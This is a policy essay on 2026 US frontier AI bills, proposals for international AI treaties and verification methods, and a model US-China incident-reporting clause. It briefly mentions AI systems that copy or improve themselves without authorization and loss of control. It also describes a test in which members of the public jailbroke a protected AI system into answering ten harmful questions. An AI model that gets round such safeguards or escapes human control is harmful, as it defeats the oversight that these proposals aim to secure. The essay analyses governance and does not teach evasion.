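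In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax. In exchange, for three years it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

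Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it preempted so much. In a statement quoted by ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, objected that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. Industry, civil society and labor groups all found reasons to oppose the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

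The case for preempting state AI laws is reasonable. Developers release the same model everywhere, and fifty sets of rules could cost a great deal without making anyone safer. A three-year clause would also expire. But every binding American rule written specifically for frontier developers has so far come from a state, and preemption would stop states from developing these rules further.

Timing is another problem, because preemption can block state laws immediately, while the federal rules that replace them may take years to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found this weakness in a framework proposed by OpenAI. The framework's testing requirement would be limited by the staffing of CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI. On liability for severe harm, the framework offered only a single principle, which someone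 would still have to turn into a workable standard.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic opposes preempting state laws unless Congress passes a federal law at least as strong as the one the company proposes. In his November essay, Amodei asks for a federal law that is mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling".

### The bills of late 2026

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of their draft in July as the FRONTIER Act. In a summary quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's sponsors still promised uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

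By December the terms had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
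|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Federal safety standards, with possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the first of these proposals that could produce a frontier limit. It would let CAISI limit the growth of companies' model capabilities or what goes into developing the models, which could include computation. CAISI could also require human oversight of AI research, and Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI development. The draft itself sets no such limits. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and AI time horizons would double about five more times in that period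 at METR's latest rate.

The SAFE AI Act draws partly on the earlier pledges and laws. Amodei's essay describes evaluators with employee-like access as a practice Anthropic has already adopted voluntarily, and the draft Act would make government evaluators compulsory. But the Act's limit on the growth of capabilities has no precedent in SB 53 or RAISE, and a shared cause could explain it just as well, since the security incidents of 2026 and the companies' own warnings had alarmed politicians of both parties.

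None of the three is law, and Trump's opposition means supporters may need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues do not say whether the lack of preemption is why, but preemption is the obvious concession to offer Republicans and developers. A compromise in 2027 could therefore look much like the June 2026 draft, with a duty to publish safety frameworks and a freeze on state laws that might have gone further.

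## Should AI diplomacy start narrow, start with a framework, or go straight to frontier limits?

No American law can stop a Chinese company from training a model, so limits that cover every leading developer would need an international agreement. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several ways to begin one, while skeptics think governments should not try.

### Separate red lines

A red line is a ban on one AI use or behavior that governments consider too dangerous to permit at all. In September 2025 two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. It urged governments to agree on such bans, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that more than 200 people signed at the start, including ten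 Nobel Prize winners and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

The main argument for starting with red lines is that rivals can accept them. The organizers call them the "lowest common denominator" among states and cite the US-China pledge on nuclear launch. They also held six workshops in five countries, where participants kept naming the same six dangers, including cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and loss of control. Officials from countries including Britain, India, Brazil and Japan attended, but the organizers mention none from the United States or China, so the workshops are weak evidence of what those two governments would sign.

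Critics complained that the organizers' examples, which range from nuclear launch to AI that poses as a human, left out superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people. If such a system would be hard to control, bans on particular uses might not restrain it. The organizers worded the call to attract a broad coalition, and they left out "extinction" because they expected the word to put off heads of state.

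The list does cover a likely step toward superintelligence, which partly answers this objection. One example would prohibit systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". That would restrict development as well as use, but the exception is wide. A company would comply if its managers approved every round of AI-run research, however fast the research went.

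Other critics said most of the examples were too vague to be lines. A ban on deploying AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, for instance, does not specify how much help is too much. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the lead organizers, answered that the exact wording must come from a dedicated negotiation. That is reasonable for a campaign, but it means the signatories have not agreed on how strict the bans should be.

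### A framework with later protocols

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas argue against building AI law from isolated treaties. They fear that the United States and its allies would write one treaty on model safety, with rules light enough to protect their lead, while China and developing countries wrote another on sharing AI's benefits. A framework convention could cover both subjects with vague duties and leave the details to protocols. It would also give governments time to learn, whereas a detailed treaty written in a hurry could commit them to poor rules for decades, because treaties with many members are hard to amend.

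The usual objection is that a framework can stay empty. Villalobos and Maas take it seriously and give figures showing how long the later agreements can take:

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Time between their entries into force |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone (Vienna) | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
| Climate | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
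| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |

The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück sees the choice of a framework as a sign of political stalemate. The same stalemate is likely to delay the protocols. While they wait, some governments may treat the framework's minimum duties as all they need to do.

To avoid this, Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid. The first treaty would contain specific, verified bans wherever governments already agree, and vaguer duties elsewhere. It would also list protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates. But a duty to negotiate doesn't ensure agreement. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promised to seek "early agreement" on chemical weapons, but took 21 years to reach one.

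Villalobos and Maas may also overestimate how much governments already agree on. One of their possible bans would cover highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods. Such systems sounded like a future danger in 2024. By late 2026, companies were selling AI agents that could complete tasks taking a skilled person more than a day, so the ban might take existing products off the market.

### A pause that depends on tests

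Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional AI safety treaty. It would require audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and of its developer's security and management. Government AI safety institutes would run the most sensitive tests. If they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to pause the model's development. The audits would begin as soon as the treaty took effect, so only the pause is conditional.

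This design could appeal to governments that disagree about the danger. Officials who dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe would expect the pause never to happen, so they would see the treaty as a modest burden, while those who fear a catastrophe would get a way to stop it. They would still have to agree on how much compute triggers oversight. The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set that threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range.

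The main weakness is that the tests may not be good enough. The UK's AI institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and small changes to a test's wording can significantly alter the results. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that can't answer hard biology questions is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that can isn't necessarily dangerous, because a novice would need much more than answers. Anthropic had the same difficulty applying its own thresholds.

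The proposal is unclear about what should happen when test results are ambiguous. In one sentence, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but in the next, the pause follows if they "determine" that it does. Suppose a model does well on quick biology tests and a longer trial is inconclusive. Development would stop under the first standard, because nobody has shown that the model is safe, but continue under the second, because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. With current tests, many disputed models would probably fall between the two standards, so the burden of proof could decide whether the treaty limited anything.

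Scholefield and colleagues expect testing to improve, and they would let the institutes demand evidence that a risk is below a set figure. The US nuclear regulator, for example, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data for a new AI model.

The treaty would also require trust between rivals. Safety institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries, so Washington would have to accept a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese model.

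### Direct limits, approached in stages

Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, argue against waiting for a warning. Developers cannot reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a safe limit has to be well below the suspected danger level. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires more intrusive inspections. While governments wait, chips also spread, and states may start building secret data centers.

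The draft restricts some AI research too, and a calculation shows why. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. The draft's monitoring begins at 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the banned level. At that rate, the time for the requirement to fall a hundredfold is

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

After that, anyone could train a model as capable as today's largest permitted one without approval. Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to train such a model. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" but hope these could be narrow.

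The obvious objection is that neither Washington nor Beijing wants such a treaty. It would give up some of AI's benefits and the American lead, and inspections could leak secrets. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft answers that political will can appear suddenly, for instance after an alarming near miss. It also describes a gradual way to get there:

1. The United States and China pledge not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. They start tracking chips at home and fund research on verification.
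2. They open secure channels between senior officials, disclose information about their most capable systems and notify each other of major training runs.
3. They negotiate verifiable limits on training and test the inspection methods together.
4. They turn these into a full agreement and bring in other countries.

The incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. Joint commitments to track chips or give notice of training runs would be more useful for enforcing a later cap, but the two governments have not announced any.

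MIRI's plan therefore has much in common with the case for starting narrow. Its advantage is that it starts from a draft of the final agreement, so officials can choose early steps that a later limit would need. Urpelainen gave similar advice on climate policy, proposing small wins guided by a larger goal. But the plan's gradual start is in some tension with its urgency, because each stage takes time and the summary gives no dates.

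### The case against binding treaties

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) accept that countries should talk about AI safety but oppose binding limits. They expect authoritarian governments to cheat and to use the talks to weaken international norms. Checking compliance would require deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would refuse to give. They also doubt that countries could agree on what "safe" means when people within a single country do not. In their view, limits would let China catch up with the United States or overtake it, so the best protection is for the United States to stay ahead.

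The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program supports the warning about cheating. The argument about the meaning of "safe" is strong against a treaty that requires AI to be safe or fair, but much weaker against a cap on training computation, because inspectors could count operations without deciding what "safe" means.

McBride and Thierer accept that inspectors could monitor nuclear weapons, partly because the components are scarce and hard to move. Scher and colleagues would rely on AI chips being similarly scarce. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML produces. Inspectors could learn a good deal by tracking those chips, without reading a company's code. McBride and Thierer argue that frontier training is rapidly becoming affordable to more countries. If so, a treaty would be harder to enforce later, which is also a reason to start sooner.

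The fear that limits would end the United States' lead applies mainly to one-sided or unenforced ones. A cap that both countries obeyed might preserve the lead, so China would have a reason to refuse it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, written less than two weeks after Xi's September visit, Salib (2026) said that China would reject a deal on the pace of AI that left it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

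That threat could work, but it resembles the brinkmanship in Beccherle and Tirole's model, in which each side prepares for talks by making a failure to agree worse for the other. China might respond by building more of its own chips, which would weaken the threat. The chip restrictions that Washington added in November could help bring about a deal only if China believed that accepting limits would end them.

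Lonergan, who wrote in November, expects less from the two governments. She notes that both worry about AI's role in nuclear decisions but are competing hard. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also saw a shared risk but looming competition. Lonergan adds that China sees AI as a possible threat to Communist Party rule. The two governments could therefore agree to keep AI under human control and mean different things by it.

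### The beliefs that divide them

Much of the dispute depends on how much time remains and how a narrow agreement would affect the chances of a broader one. Suppose a direct campaign for frontier limits has a 5 percent chance of success each year, and a narrow agreement takes two years to negotiate, during which nobody can pursue frontier limits. After that, the yearly chance would be 12 percent if the agreement helped, or still 5 percent if it had no effect.

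| Years until limits would come too late | Direct campaign | Narrow agreement first, if it helps | Narrow agreement first, if inert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 32% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 64% | 34% |

These invented figures show why people who agree about the danger can disagree about where to begin. With three years left, the direct campaign is slightly better even if the narrow agreement would help, but with ten years left, a helpful narrow agreement is clearly worth the delay.

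Nobody knows when AI will automate its own research and development. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates run from 2028 to 2033. If governments signed an agreement now and tightened it as quickly as they made the first major revisions to the Montreal Protocol, they would do so in the second half of 2029, between those dates. If they moved at the pace of the climate and biodiversity conventions, whose first protocols took effect a decade or more after the conventions were signed, they would tighten it after both dates. A framework convention is therefore a much better choice for someone who expects decades of gradual progress.

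How much a narrow agreement would help depends partly on whether the narrow harm and the general danger have the same cause. CFCs and halons both damaged the ozone layer, so similar limits suited both. A rule on nuclear launch would do little about a system whose general abilities made it dangerous. A rule against AI that can carry out major cyberattacks would come closer to addressing the general danger, because officials would have to test what models can do.

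A narrow AI rule that is closely connected to frontier limits may do more to prepare for them, but it might also do more to persuade people that they are unnecessary. In the carbon tax experiments, a nudge reduced support for the tax only when the nudge addressed the same problem as the tax.

The two-year delay in the example depends on political attention being scarce. If governments could negotiate both agreements at once, starting narrow would cause no delay. The evidence that attention is scarce is mixed. Preferential trade deals appear to have crowded out world trade talks, but members of the US Congress proposed their strongest AI bills within weeks of a voluntary accord at the White House. Attention is probably scarcer in talks between the US and China, because the same officials handle both AI and tariffs.

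People also disagree about whether rivals can build trust before a crisis. In the Beijing experiment, groups that raised their stakes gradually cooperated more often than groups that jumped to high stakes, which gives some reason for hope. But European governments took 15 years to go from voluntary notices of military exercises to limits on tanks and aircraft, and China has cut off military talks when relations were bad. If rivals can't build trust first, governments should use the time before a crisis to prepare, as the chemical weapons negotiators did by keeping a draft treaty up to date.

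## How could a narrow AI agreement be written so that it can widen?

Negotiators can make a narrow agreement easier to widen by including certain clauses from the start. Each of these clauses has failed in at least one case, so none guarantees that the agreement will widen.

### Clauses that make widening easier

The easiest way is to state that the agreement is a minimum, so any country may do more. The Montreal Protocol and the Council of Europe's AI convention both say this. Such a statement allows stricter rules but does not cause countries to adopt them, and opponents can still challenge those rules on other grounds. World trade rules, for example, let a country set stricter food standards than the international ones if it has a scientific justification. The EU banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, then lost the resulting trade case in 1998 because it had not based the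 ban on a proper risk assessment. Given CORSIA's history, it may also help to add that no party may cite the agreement as a reason to object to another party's stricter limits.

A technical panel that reports on fixed dates gives governments shared facts and a regular occasion to act on them. Montreal's panels did this well but could not make the parties act on feedstocks. An AI panel would have to report far more often than every four years. Finke warns that if governments ask it for one overall estimate of the danger, they may reject the answer because they weigh unemployment, rogue systems and other risks differently. They are less likely to reject answers to narrower questions, such as whether skilled testers can still get a model to help with a biological weapon.

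If an agreement lets its members tighten limits by vote, as the Montreal Protocol's adjustment rule does, governments don't have to ratify each change. The difficulty is deciding whether to bind countries that lose the vote. Members of the International Whaling Commission can change catch limits by a three-quarters majority, but the change does not bind a member that objects in time. Norway objected to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling and still hunts whales. In an agreement between two governments, voting adds nothing, because a majority requires both to agree.

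The United States and China would need to set a review date for agreeing on the next step and write down what happens if they fail to agree. That default has to be the stricter outcome. Under the 1987 Montreal text, the halving of CFC consumption went ahead unless the parties voted to cancel it. By contrast, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ran for ten years with one possible extension of up to five, and then its limits lapsed. Even a strict default fails if lawmakers keep postponing it, as the EU did with long-haul flights and could do again after its proposed 2032 review.

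A promise to negotiate wider limits is the easiest clause to obtain and the weakest. Article IX of the Biological Weapons Convention committed members to negotiate a ban on chemical weapons, but that treaty took another 21 years. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have been required since 1970 to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. When the Marshall Islands sued three nuclear powers over the duty to negotiate, the International Court of Justice dismissed the cases in 2016 without deciding whether they had met it. Attaching a deadline and a first draft of the wider limits to the agreement would make stalling more obvious, though it couldn't force anyone to sign.

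### Which inspection methods carry over

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how inspectors could locate AI chips, check that known chips are not performing a large training run, and confirm that a test result comes from the right model. The paper does not sort these methods by whether a narrow agreement could use them first, but a reader could do so from its descriptions.

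| Method | Narrow agreement that could use it | Use in enforcing a training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Almost any | Direct |
| Counting chips in data centers | One on chips | Necessary first step |
| Chips that report their own location | One on chips | The same, once they resist tampering |
| Secure testing of a rival's model | One on dangerous capabilities | Limited: it shows what a model can do, not how much computation went into it |
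| Compute accounting | Probably none | Central |
| Limits on links between chips | Probably none | Could rule out large training runs without access to code |

Inspectors could begin counting chips immediately and install cameras to make sure declared chips stay where they are. They could instead verify a chip's location by timing its responses to servers at known places, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake those responses.

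Compute accounting has little use outside a limit on training. A data center's operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the unverified remainder must be too small for a forbidden training run. Suppose a center has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, and inspectors verify 95 percent of a month's work. The remainder is

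10,000 × 720 hours × 5% = 360,000 chip-hours

or about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is half of the 10²⁴ FLOP above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. Two months of unverified work would be enough to break the cap, and so would one month at two such centers working together.

Inspectors could verify the register by rerunning some of the declared work in a data center that both countries trust not to leak secrets. Building such a center would be hard. A simpler method is to give a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another and only slow links to everything else. The group can still answer users' questions, but it exchanges data with other chips too slowly to be used efficiently in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

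They judge that the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of research before use. A narrow agreement could therefore include a joint research program on methods it does not yet need. Otherwise, governments that decide they want a cap might have to wait years for those methods.

### Terms for relaxing the limits or leaving

Governments may accept a limit more readily if they know how it could end. None of the treaties that Finke surveyed, which include arms treaties and the Paris Agreement, says what would have to be true for the whole agreement to end because it had done its job. They mainly say how a dissatisfied member can leave. Finke therefore graded several possible conditions for raising a cap on training computation:

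| Condition | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Countries create one global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Finke gives the most weight to tracking the real risk, which favors the last condition, but "enough" is hard to define. He describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system answer ten harmful questions, and none got answers to all ten. When the test was opened to the public, several people got answers to all ten within five days, so a treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

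His solution is to start the cap at once and settle the conditions for relaxing it later. The cap would last five years, during which a new organization would propose those conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. This design postpones only the terms for loosening the limits, whereas the Vienna Convention postponed the limits. Its weakness is that the cap ends by default, so a government that wanted it gone could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Keeping the cap until the parties agreed would prevent this, but fewer governments might sign.

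Finke would also let a member leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center took that long, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analyzed. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would omit the right to leave. Such rights have weakened arms treaties before. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses.

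### The incident channel in five clauses

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) gives the incident channel one sentence, just above a loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. It does not define an AI incident. A version designed to widen could read as follows, with purely illustrative numbers:

1. Definition: A serious incident is a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, theft, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers lives or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response.
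2. Deadline: Each government warns the other within two hours of learning of a serious incident that could affect it. Each requires its AI developers to report such incidents to it within one hour.
3. Joint technical group: Five experts from each country meet every three months and review every reported incident. Six of the ten must agree that an event was a serious incident.
4. Trigger: Clause 5 applies after three serious incidents in twelve months. An incident that one government hid and the other discovered counts twice.
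5. Consequence: Talks on limits to AI training begin within 30 days. If they produce no agreement within a further 180 days, each government starts notifying the other of every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and continues until both agree to stop.

The definition adapts one that Karson and Koh give in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The deadline is short because American and Chinese security experts have warned that an AI incident could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). A call on the existing telephone link between the two defense ministries requires 48 hours' notice.

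Clause 2 covers companies because governments often don't have the information. The usual model for such a channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, through which Washington and Moscow have exchanged notices since the 1980s about weapons they own, but AI developers are mostly private. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that some recent hacking incidents became known only when the companies reported them, and argues that a channel is pointless without regulation of those companies.

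If the group confirmed a third incident on October 1, talks would have to open by October 31, and if they failed, members would have to start reporting training runs in late April. With Finke's four months' notice, a government could give notice when the talks opened and leave by March, before the reporting began. To prevent this, the notice period would have to be longer than the talks, or the duty to report training runs would have to continue after a member left.

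The trigger also gives governments a reason to hide incidents. If serious incidents happened independently at an average rate of three a year, the chance of at least three in a given year would be

1 − e⁻³ × (1 + 3 + 3²/2) ≈ 58 percent

If the governments reported only half of them and nobody discovered the rest, the average would fall to 1.5 and the chance to 19 percent. Counting hidden incidents twice would help only if someone found them. Karson and Koh avoid the problem by keeping their channel voluntary and free of enforceable commitments. A trigger could thus make the channel worse at preventing misunderstandings, its immediate purpose, and that may be too great a loss.

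### What each government would refuse

Washington would probably refuse clauses 4 and 5. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent called it "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead over China and said he did not want to stifle innovation. A trigger would start talks about slowing that lead at a time no president had chosen. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports talks but warns against letting them drift toward enforceable limits, and gives the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of where talks can lead. Such critics would reject the clauses because they allow the agreement to widen.

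Washington would probably accept the first half of clause 2, since Bessent has said, according to EconoTimes, that either side should be able to warn the other quickly. The one-hour rule for companies would be much harder to get accepted, because the administration prefers voluntary cooperation with developers, and even New York's law allows them 72 hours.

Beijing may object most to the deadline. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China sees the AI dialogue partly as a way to stabilize the whole relationship. If so, Beijing would want to be able to suspend the dialogue to show displeasure, and a binding deadline would prevent that. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the American bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided in 2001. China would probably also refuse to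 give notice of training runs, because the notices would show Washington how well its chip restrictions were working.

Both governments could accept clause 1 if it excluded their own military and intelligence operations. An expert at Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, considers misuse by nonstate actors the most promising subject for early cooperation. But in the first hours after an event, it may be unclear whether it was an accident, a crime or an attack, so the duty to warn should apply before that is known.

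Clause 3 has the best prospects. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose technical subgroups and joint reviews after incidents, modeled on the two countries' talks about encounters between their ships and aircraft. They note that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular and the scope stays narrow, which suggests that widening one could put it at risk. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends holding any talks on regulation separately. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* is more hopeful, and expects a working group to begin with easy exchanges of information and move on to deeper cooperation.

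A realistic compromise would keep clauses 1 and 3, make clause 2 voluntary, and replace the trigger with a duty to hold a ministerial meeting within 30 days of a third serious incident. The meeting would put wider measures on the agenda when governments were most alarmed, though it would not itself impose any limits.

### Would easy widening keep countries out?

A general objection is that a clause that makes an agreement easy to widen may stop governments from joining at all. Research on treaty design partly supports this. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that governments unsure how an agreement's benefits will be divided can sign for a limited term and renegotiate once they know more. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term partly because countries such as Italy and West Germany did not want to bind themselves forever.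 Her later work on a random sample of treaties found that limited terms were more common where governments faced more uncertainty. This doesn't prove that limited terms brought in members who would otherwise have stayed out.

It is also evidence about the freedom to loosen or leave, whereas a tightening clause exposes a government to more risk. Suppose a narrow agreement is worth 2 to a government, and there is a 30 percent chance that the other members will later widen it in a way that costs the government 10. Joining is worth

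2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1

so the government stays out. If it could leave after the widening at a cost of only 1, joining would be worth 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, and it would sign. Pairing easy tightening with easy exit therefore protects participation at the start, but the most reluctant members may be gone by the time the wider limits apply.

Another way around the problem is to choose who joins first. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom modeled groups of countries that want different amounts of cooperation. In their model, a group that starts with the most willing countries and gradually admits others can end up with deeper cooperation than one that includes everyone from the start, because the founders set demanding rules before the reluctant countries have a say.

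That approach works badly for frontier limits, which need both the United States and China, because both are reluctant. It works better for an agreement on tracking chips, which the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few other producers could begin without China. They could attach conditions to the chips and chipmaking machines they sell, and China would then have to decide whether better access to chips was worth accepting rules it had not helped write.
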